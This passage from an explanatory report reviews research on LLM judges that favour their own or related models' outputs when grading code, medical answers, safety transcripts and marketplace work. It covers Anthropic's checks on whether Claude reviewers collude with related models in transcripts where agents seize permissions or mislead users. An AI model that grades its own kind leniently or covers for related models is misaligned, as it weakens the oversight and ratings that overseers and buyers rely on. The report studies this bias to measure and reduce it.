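Removing the rubric didn't help either. The judges had been scoring each answer on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, before ranking them all. When the researchers asked only for a ranking by overall quality, on 100 questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. Only Qwen 3.8 27B's bias was no longer clearly above zero, and it had been the smallest to begin with.

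Self-preference looks different in the scores than in the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 94% of their competitors, probably because it scores everything strictly. A buyer's agent built on Terra could give a related model's work a harsh-looking rating and still hire that model over a better competitor. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the agent was biased against itself.

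The bias was smaller in conversations. When the same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, judges favored their own by 0.53 to 0.62 places on average, with no clear change as the conversations grew longer.

### A smaller effect in safety grading

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond safely to 500 prompts involving risks to children. The team had reason to look for self-preference because the three models that grade the responses, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are also among the models tested. Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the final grade.

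The researchers used a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 7,489 individual verdicts to predict whether a judge would call a response unacceptable. After adjusting for some judges being stricter and some models giving worse responses, they estimated that when the judge and the response came from the same family, this lowered the log-odds of the judge calling the response unacceptable by 0.35.

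The odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when a judge graded a response from its own model family. A response that would otherwise have a 50% chance of failing would have about a 41% chance, and a 10% chance would fall to about 7%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call the effect modest. It is small compared with the differences between the seven models tested, whose failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 still had a low failure rate when the researchers removed it from the panel of judges.

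The single estimate covers all three judges, so one of them could be much more biased than the others. With each response, the judges also saw up to four similar responses that people had already labeled acceptable or unacceptable. These examples may have kept the judges' standards closer to human ones, and an ordinary buyer's agent would not have them.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Anthropic has tested its models for leniency because it uses Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models' behavior. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that a reviewer could "intentionally, or accidentally, collude" with a model it recognizes as itself or a closely related model.

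The test uses transcripts in which an agent sometimes does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The grader scores how safely the agent behaved in each transcript twice, once with a prompt that attributes the transcript to Claude and once with a prompt that attributes it to another company's model. The bias is the difference between the two scores.

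Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed Claude had written the transcript, especially if the instructions reminded it that it was Claude. The same belief changed the scores from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and the effect on Sonnet 4.6 was between those of Haiku and the Opus models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of about 0.1 points.

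These figures are consistent with the much larger ones from medicine and code. A smaller Claude model wrote all the transcripts in the Mythos Preview test, and Anthropic chose it so that no grader would be reading its own work. The test therefore isolates the effect of believing that Claude is the author. It can't detect a judge's preference for its own style, or mistakes that a judge makes both when writing and when reviewing. Ansari and colleagues also found that names had little effect, and the bias in their experiment appeared without them.

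### Why the sizes do not fit on one scale

In these experiments, judges favor their own work more often than they disfavor it, and the bias varies greatly between judges. OpenAI's models had the largest bias on all three of Pombal and colleagues' benchmarks and in the medical rankings, where the Claude models were closer to the middle or bottom. The effect sizes of 20 times, three places, 30% lower odds and a tenth of a point can't be meaningfully converted into a common unit.

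The ratio grows when a judge gets better at catching other models' failures, while a bias measured in ranking places depends on how many answers are ranked and how close they are in quality. The standards also differ, since a program decides which code fails, but the only standard for the medical rankings is other models' judgments.

Two measures of the same judgments can disagree. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80, meaning it wrongly passed failed criteria at a lower rate in its own answers than in unrelated models' answers. Yet it also gave itself 2.6 extra points. Both can be true because Scout's answers failed more criteria than any other model's, about 25,000 compared with 12,000 for GPT-5, so even a lower error rate can produce more undeserved credit.

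## Do models also favor relatives built on the same lineage?

An agent in a marketplace usually rates the work of another company's agent. The two agents may use the same model, models from the same family, or models that share only some training data. If judges favor only text from their own exact model, the problem would mostly disappear once buyers and sellers ran different versions. But one popular family could bias ratings across a whole market if judges also favor related models.

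### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*League of LLMs* (2025), a study in which models grade one another, shows why favoritism toward related models is hard to measure. Three OpenAI judges gave OpenAI models' answers an average score of 79.9 and other companies' models' answers 70.9. For two DeepSeek judges, the gap was only 0.85 points. The OpenAI judges' larger gap may reflect bias or, as the study acknowledges, better answers from OpenAI's models.

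Awuni and colleagues found a way to remove this ambiguity. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), which anyone can download and run. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 open-ended English prompts, which made six pairs of answers per prompt. The judges, one from each family, never scored their own output. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

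An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c. It has four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j,c)

Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is how generously judge j rates in general, and b(c) is candidate c's strength as rated by all the judges. γ(j,c) is the extra support judge j gives candidate c. For a family f, family preference is γ(f,f).

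By convention, the b terms add up to zero, and so do the γ terms for any one judge or any one candidate. The scores in each comparison total exactly one point, so each judge's average is 0.5 and a(j) is zero for every judge.

The obvious test, and the one behind the OpenAI figures, looks along a judge's row: its support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. Because the b terms add up to zero, the other three families have an average strength of −b(f)/3, and the same reasoning applies to γ. The difference is therefore

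row comparison = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f,f)]

which mixes the family's strength with the judge's preference. The alternative is to hold the candidate fixed and look down its column: the support it gets from its own family's judge, minus the average support it gets from the other three judges. All four judges see the same answers, so b(f) cancels:

column comparison = 4/3 × γ(f,f)

The two comparisons give very different pictures of the same judgments:

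| Family | Own judge's support for it | Other judges' support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

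When judges are compared on the same candidate's answers, down the columns, the Qwen and Yi judges show the same preference for their own family, 7.6 percentage points. Comparing along the rows makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look neutral because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen wrote the best answers, and even the other judges gave them more than half their support. Yi wrote the weakest, which its own judge treated as about average while the other judges gave them only 0.421. The row figures closely follow the families' overall ability, with a correlation of 0.95, while the column figures don't.

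Across all four families, a family's answers win an average of 6.7 percentage points more often when the judge is a relative, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 8.4. A tie counts as half a win.

The order of the answers affected the verdicts more than family did. When the order changed, the judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so on 79%. Reversed pairs count as ties and add nothing to the lift, so the 6.7-point lift may understate the preference. The lift was 21 points among pairs with a consistent verdict, but this subset contains many more of Qwen's judgments than Gemma's, so 21 points isn't a corrected estimate.

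### Does quality explain the extra support?

As a further check on quality, Awuni and colleagues had three language researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers. They dropped one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, a shared family raised the log-odds of support by 0.370, which is an increase of about 45% in the odds. When Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to the statistical model, the log-odds estimate barely changed, to 0.382.

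Adding the human verdict is a weaker check than it looks. All four judges saw each pair, so the human verdict on a pair is the same for the related judge as for the others. It therefore can't explain a difference between them, and including it could hardly have changed the result. A Qwen judge might still be detecting real strengths in Qwen answers that other judges miss. Testing this would require counting how often people agreed with the related judge when it disagreed with the rest.

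The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The main run used compressed versions of the judges, and a run with smaller, uncompressed judges gave nearly the same lift, 6.6 points. Without the Qwen judge, the lift fell to 3.7 points. On prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, the lift was 3.9 points, compared with 7.7 on the other two sources. The researchers also tried 72 combinations of prompt source, judge size and treatment of ties, and all gave a positive lift, from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

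A lift of this size can change which candidate wins. The researchers used the verdict of all four judges as a balanced reference and compared it with the verdicts of panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The panels' verdicts differed from the reference on 18.5% of pairs.

Some of that 18.5% comes from causes other than family preference. Any change to a small panel will flip some close calls, and removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2% to 13% of outcomes. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the reference on 58% of pairs, mostly because Gemma often chose whichever answer came first. A buyer who sees one rating from one agent can't tell these causes apart.

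### Commercial models

The four families in that study are open models from 2024, but most agents on sale run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested older GPT and Claude models along with Llama and Mistral models. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and three trained people also scored every answer.

The researchers then predicted each judge's scores from the human scores, allowing for how strict the judge was and how closely its scores tracked the human ones. They added one term for the judge's own answers and another for its relatives' answers. GPT and Claude judges scored relatives' answers higher than the human scores would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges did not favor their relatives, which roughly fits Llama's small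 lift in the four-family study.

The effects were small, with self-preference around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most scores fell between 0.9 and 1, where 0.02 is enough to reorder close competitors. The method also assumes that judges and people otherwise have the same preferences. If GPT judges score a certain way of organizing an answer higher than people do, and GPT models tend to write that way, the method will count this as family preference. Length is the most obvious feature that judges and people might score differently, and controlling for it left the estimates almost unchanged.

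For the newest models, the best evidence comes from the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, who tested two models from each of four companies. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. For a model's own answer, the gap was 1.22 places.

The researchers caution that the family figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate relatives. The two effects can still be roughly separated if the self-ranking and the relative's ranking each make up half of the family figure. Let x be the number of places by which a model favors its own answer over the outside judges' ranking, and y the same for its relative's answer. The family figure gives (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The 1.22 figure compares a model with all seven other judges, including its relative, so x − y/7 = 1.22. These equations give x ≈ 1.39 and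 y ≈ 1.16.

By this estimate, a model's preference for its sibling's medical answers was more than 80% as strong as its preference for its own. This is a problem for marketplaces, because a buyer's agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol would hardly be more neutral in reviewing GPT-5.6 Terra's work than Terra itself. But the averages cover all four companies, and some pairs of siblings may favor each other much less.

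Other recent judges differ in whether they favor or disfavor models from their own family. In *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI assistants serve their users, GPT-5.2 picked GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5 over strong models from other companies in 76% to 83% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to those of GPT-5.1 more than 74% of the time. Quality alone is unlikely to explain both results. Claude Opus 4.7 consistently leaned against answers from the Claude family.

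### Models that make the same mistakes

A family name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity directly by how often two models give the same answers, in particular the same wrong ones.

Simple agreement won't do, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

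similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 3%. The expected agreement is therefore 52%. If the models actually give the same answer 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

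In the experiment, nine judges without an answer key marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge and reasoning test. Goel and colleagues calculated how similar each model was to each judge from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The more a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84.

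Quality could explain much of that correlation, as in a row comparison, because good judges tend to resemble good models, whose answers deserve to pass. When the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. It was generally weaker for the larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% against 41%.

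As with self-preference, some of this apparent favoritism may occur because a judge that doesn't know the right answer tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, whoever made them.

More capable models were also more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. A reviewer from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems, a problem that grows when a reputation score pools many raters.

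These results are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would need to make a model less like its judge without making it worse, and they don't yet know how to do that. The leaderboard data also predate the current models, so the trend may have stopped or reversed since.

### Descent through training data

Distillation can also make relatives of models from different companies. *Preference Leakage* tests whether a judge favors "students" trained on its own text or a relative's. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, the researchers trained a separate copy of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They started with versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that the students would not already have habits from another teacher.

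The students of two teachers then competed, with both teachers as judges. The preference leakage score is how much a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50%, and the excess is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. The researchers average this figure over the two students. Like a column comparison, the score compares how different judges rate the same work.

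When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, the score was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. The near-zero score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial, because it only measures differences between the two judges. If they have similar writing styles and preferences, each could favor its own and the other's students over everyone else's, and the score would still be zero.

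The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
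| An older series from the same company (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The second row covers two generations of descent. A student of GPT-4o wrote training data for a fresh copy of Mistral, and GPT-4o favored this "grandchild" almost as much as a direct student. A shared company name mattered much less than descent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI also makes, showed little sign of favoring GPT-4o's students, while GPT-4o clearly favored a Mistral model descended from it.

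The judges favored their students without needing to recognize them. When asked directly, they identified their students' answers with 30% to 53% accuracy, no better than guessing. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, because a small program trained to find them could tell which of the three teachers had taught the model that wrote an answer 82% of the time. Hiding an agent's name and owner would therefore do little to prevent this kind of preference.

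The preference also depends on how a student learns from its teacher. The score was only 5.2% when students trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of on its text. When the researchers mixed the teacher's text with other data, the score rose with the proportion of teacher text, and they found no proportion below which the preference vanished.

Leaderboard rankings offer weak evidence of the effect outside the laboratory. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. The Vicuna models are related to GPT-4 through their training data. AlpacaEval also ranked GPT-4 itself one place higher. Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the two leaderboards differ in more than their judges.

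### Mixed and missing effects

Other studies find weaker preferences, or none. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score every caption. To measure how much each judge favored each writer's captions, they adjusted the scores for the judge's strictness and the writer's overall quality.

Four of the models are built on Qwen language models, though not all by the same developer. They form 12 ordered pairs of judge and relative, and the judge favored the relative's captions in nine. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models has a higher count, so models probably do favor relatives, though not consistently.

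LLaVA-1.5 is a clearer case. Two of its successors reuse parts of its training pipeline, and it scored their captions 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other's captions, and they have no known connection. The most extreme score in the reference-based test was the low score LLaVA-1.5 gave to Qwen2.5-VL's captions.

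Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family effect. Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a judge rated an answer above or below the average of the three. They then subtracted the human raters' figure for the same answer and the average figure for judges outside the family. The remaining differences were +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam-M, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama, all well within the range expected by chance.

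This test is careful because it controls for both human opinion and the outside judges. But the judges were poor at the task. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores and 0.18 with one another. If a judge's scores on these answers are mostly noise, a moderate preference could easily go undetected. The test used 135 questions, and its results don't show how large a preference it would have missed.

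*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they shouldn't act, also checked its judge, GPT-5.4, for bias. GPT-5.4 gave its relative GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%. For the same behavior, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave GPT-5.5 51.2%, and the open model GLM-5 gave it 55.2%. GPT-5.4's score fell between the two outside scores, so the comparison doesn't show favoritism. GPT-5.4 also agreed with the majority of human annotators on 97% of the responses they checked, which left little room for favoritism.

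The other, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), has agents explain what parts of a neural network do. It reports no consistent advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations by agents running on GPT, Gemini and other models. On accuracy, however, each judge scored its own model's agent higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 gave the GPT agent 0.73, while the Gemini judge gave it 0.67. The Gemini agent got 0.90 from the Gemini judge and 0.85 from GPT-5.4, and both judges gave the Claude agent 0.77. This pattern disappeared for description quality, where the Gemini judge scored even GPT's work higher than GPT-5.4 did. These figures concern a model's own work, where any preference should be easiest to find.

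### What might explain the difference

The judging format probably explains some of the disagreement. Judges chose between answers in the four-family study and the medical rankings, but assessed one piece of work at a time in the Indian health study and *AgentAbstain*. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that self-preference was worst in pairwise comparison.

The kind of work being judged also matters. Judges from three companies mostly agreed on whether an agent had acted or held back, which is close to a factual question. Deciding which of two medical answers is better depends more on taste. But judges can favor some models even when the work is checkable, as they did in Goel and colleagues' experiment, where the questions had definite answers. Neutrality seems to depend on whether the judge can work out the answer itself.

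Family labels also group models that may have little in common. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o share a developer, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo barely favored GPT-4o's students. In the Indian health study, the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies, and the two Qwen 3 judges were the fourth most similar pair. Sorting judges by company will obscure any effect that depends on shared training data or shared mistakes. One measurable form of likeness is how predictable a text is to a judge, and this accounts for much of the statistical association in the four-family study.

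Finally, every column comparison depends on the outside judges it uses as a baseline. Suppose Qwen and Llama judges both overlook customers whose names are spelled two ways, and give the faulty script a 95. Both ratings are wrong, but the measured family preference is zero because the outsider was as lenient as the relative. If models from different companies come to share more mistakes, measured family preference could shrink without the ratings getting any better.

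## Why do models favor their own output?

The retailer's agent might give a faulty script 95 because it recognizes its own model's work. It might favor code it finds easy to predict, as its own model's code usually is. It might miss the customers with two spellings for the same reason the coding agent did. Or training might have led both agents to treat the same features as signs of good code, such as long comments and elaborate error messages, whether or not the retailer wants them.

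More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Whose work should benefit | What should reduce the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Work that the judge takes for its own, rightly or wrongly | Disguising the author |
| Familiarity | Any text the judge finds easy to predict | Rewording the text |
| Shared blind spots | Any work with a mistake the judge would make itself | A check that catches the mistake |
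| Shared standards | Any work with the qualities the judge learned to value | A judge with different training |

### Do models recognize their own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. By "recognition" they mean only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has any notion of itself.

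GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its own summaries only from human-written ones. To see whether recognition leads to self-preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries had risen roughly in line with their accuracy. The same happened with articles from a news collection they had not trained on.

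Evaluators slightly preferred the old summaries to the fine-tuned models' new ones, so the models had not simply started writing better summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition is the cause. In both tasks, the model saw two summaries and answered "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick its own summary in one task might keep doing so in the other. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, and the results fell along the same line. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning did not distort the relationship, but it could also mean that something else, such as how decisively a model answers, affects both scores. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed this setting in 2026, they found no excess self-preference.

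Researchers can also test recognition by telling the judge who the author is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. The same models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited it to "another language model". All ten judges showed this gap, and it was about the same regardless of who had actually made the selection.

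In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

A judge's belief about authorship can therefore bias its ratings, though this doesn't show that judges form such beliefs without being told. A model's name also seems to have much less effect than the words "your own". In the medical rankings, the bias was present when names were hidden and shrank slightly when judges could see them. Ansari and colleagues had instructed the judges not to guess which model wrote each answer. A model may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

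Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, when judges correctly said they had written the code, they were 1.88 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed as they were for unrelated models' code. When they did not claim their own code, they were 0.72 times as likely. The difference between claimed and unclaimed outputs was smaller for medical answers (1.01 and 0.78) and unclear for simple writing instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

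Overlooked bugs could also explain this result, which looks like strong evidence for recognition. A judge that misses a bug would wrongly pass the code, and seeing nothing wrong with it may also make the judge more likely to say that it wrote the code.

### Do models prefer text that is easy to predict?

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a particular model to predict. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

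perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

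Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether low perplexity explains self-preference. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request. With each of six early open models as the judge, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers and how often the judge and people preferred each one. Four of the six models favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

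The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. Among pairs with similar gaps in perplexity, authorship made little difference to the same four models' judgments. This suggests that these judges favored their own answers because the text was familiar, and would have favored equally familiar answers from any other model.

But familiarity doesn't always produce self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers. Yet Wataoka and colleagues found that it underrated its own answers compared with human verdicts. They also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. They found the same preference for predictable text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but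 only when these models judged other models' answers.

Familiarity could also explain why judges favor relatives. In the 2026 study of four model families, relatives' text had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for other text. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family coefficient fell by 61%, though this overlap doesn't establish a cause.

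Pombal and colleagues found that some self-preference remains even among familiar texts. They used perplexity to rank the outputs each judge had graded, then looked at the most predictable quarter. On programming problems, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on writing instructions. But that quarter is a broad group, and a judge's own work may still be the most predictable part of it. The method provides little evidence about less familiar text, because few of a judge's own outputs fall into the other three quarters.

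### Shared mistakes and shared standards

A judge can pass faulty work without recognizing it or finding it familiar, because it can't see the fault. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 of their models had failed, so the right verdict was always "not satisfied". If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, their agreement on which failures to pass would have been about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five judges from different companies scored 0.31 on writing instructions and 0.15 on code.

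These judges shared some blind spots despite having different developers. That alone wouldn't make a judge favor its own work, because it would overlook the same mistake in anyone's work. Blind spots produce self-preference only if a judge misses its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. This is likely, since the weights that produced a mistake are also used to check for it. But blind spots can't be the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues found that two large models favored their own version of a wrong answer over another model's version of the same answer.

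When a model favors its own work because of shared standards, the work may contain no mistakes. Wataoka and colleagues describe a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, then gave a list and offered to refine it. The person and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that advanced models may choose between similarly good answers by how well each answer follows the policies the models learned in training.

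GPT-4's overall record in that experiment fits this account. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. But familiarity could produce the same numbers, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure how familiar the answers were to GPT-4.

Models can also share standards that people don't hold, and adding more LLM judges doesn't remove a bias they all have. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models describe themselves with how others rate their behavior. LLM judges' ratings matched the models' self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same behavior did not. The judges also relied more on length than people did when rating how wordy a text was (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people).

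The story experiment is a rare attempt to test a model's taste separately from its writing. Every selection drew on the same prewritten sentences, so no judge could favor its own wording. The models' tastes still differed enough that a simple program could match a selection to the right one of the ten models 51% of the time. If shared standards cause self-preference, judges should have rated their own selections higher even without labels.

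Seven of the ten models favored their own selections on average. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighboring scores more than 80% of the time. With those two included, the main analysis estimated a preference of 0.18 points out of seven, but an analysis that allowed the effect to vary between judges found no clear preference. The test may also have missed some of the models' taste, because they chose the elements they considered most useful for a story but rated the selections on four other qualities.

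### What happens when the wording changes?

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to separate style from content by rewording answers. Five models read long passages and answered multiple-choice questions, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with access to the passage. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and dropped verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

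In the first experiment, a separate model chose synonyms to replace two words in the judge's own answer. Judges became less able to identify their own answers and less likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. The drop was larger than when judges assessed the same change in other models' answers. In 2,500 comparisons, thirty human annotators showed no preference between the original and altered versions, so lower quality probably doesn't explain the drop.

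Four additional judges had similar results, in percent:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, before | Chose its own wrong answer, after | Identified its own answer, before | Identified its own answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

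Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop to weaker recognition, but Mistral's results are hard to explain this way. It almost never identified its own answers, yet it chose the wrong ones as often as Kimi and gpt-oss did, and the synonyms helped it most. Familiarity may be a better explanation, because a synonym chosen by another model also makes the text less predictable to the judge. The experiment changes recognition and familiarity at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

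A test on code has the same problem. An outside model rewrote the judges' faulty solutions in a different programming style without changing what they did. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-3.5's correct solution over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23%, although its ability to recognize its own code did not fall. When Llama-3.1-70B compared its solutions with GPT-4o's, the rewriting reduced its recognition but did not change its choices. These results come from few problems, but they give little reason to think that recognition drives the choice.

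In every case in the table, most of the preference remained after the synonym replacement. Mahbub and Feng therefore had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected this to reduce self-preference again, but self-preference increased, and judges identified their original answer as their own more often.

Even without the difference in style, the judges could still see which answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief". A judge that misread the passage when answering is likely to misread it again when judging, however the two answers are worded. The result also suggests that asking a model "which did you write?" partly measures which answer it agrees with, which weakens Pombal and colleagues' evidence for recognition. But the paraphrasing may have given the judge's own answer an unfair advantage, because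 a judge that disagrees with an answer might restate it less convincingly.

The researchers also tested style against belief by pairing the judge's wrong option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, so their own wording sometimes outweighed their original answer. The two weaker models became less likely to choose it, perhaps because a stronger rival had now written a better explanation for their wrong option.

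Style therefore has an effect, but in this task it seems smaller than the effect of getting the question wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading test, two of three judges favored other models' wrong answers at least as much as their own. The third, Llama 4 Scout, gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were self-preference.

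### What the cause means for a marketplace

Marketplaces can easily hide the names of agents and their models. This would help if buyers' agents gave higher ratings to work they knew came from their own model. But it would do little about bias from familiarity, because a buyer's agent would still see work written the way its own model writes. Hiding names would also prevent later buyers from discounting ratings from agents that share a model with the seller.

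A marketplace could also have an unrelated model reword each piece of work before review. That might remove some of the advantage of a familiar style, at least for reports and marketing copy. It wouldn't help the retailer, because the reworded script would still drop customers whose names have two spellings, and an agent that doesn't check for them would still score it 95. A test file containing such customers would reveal the error, whichever model wrote or reviewed the code.

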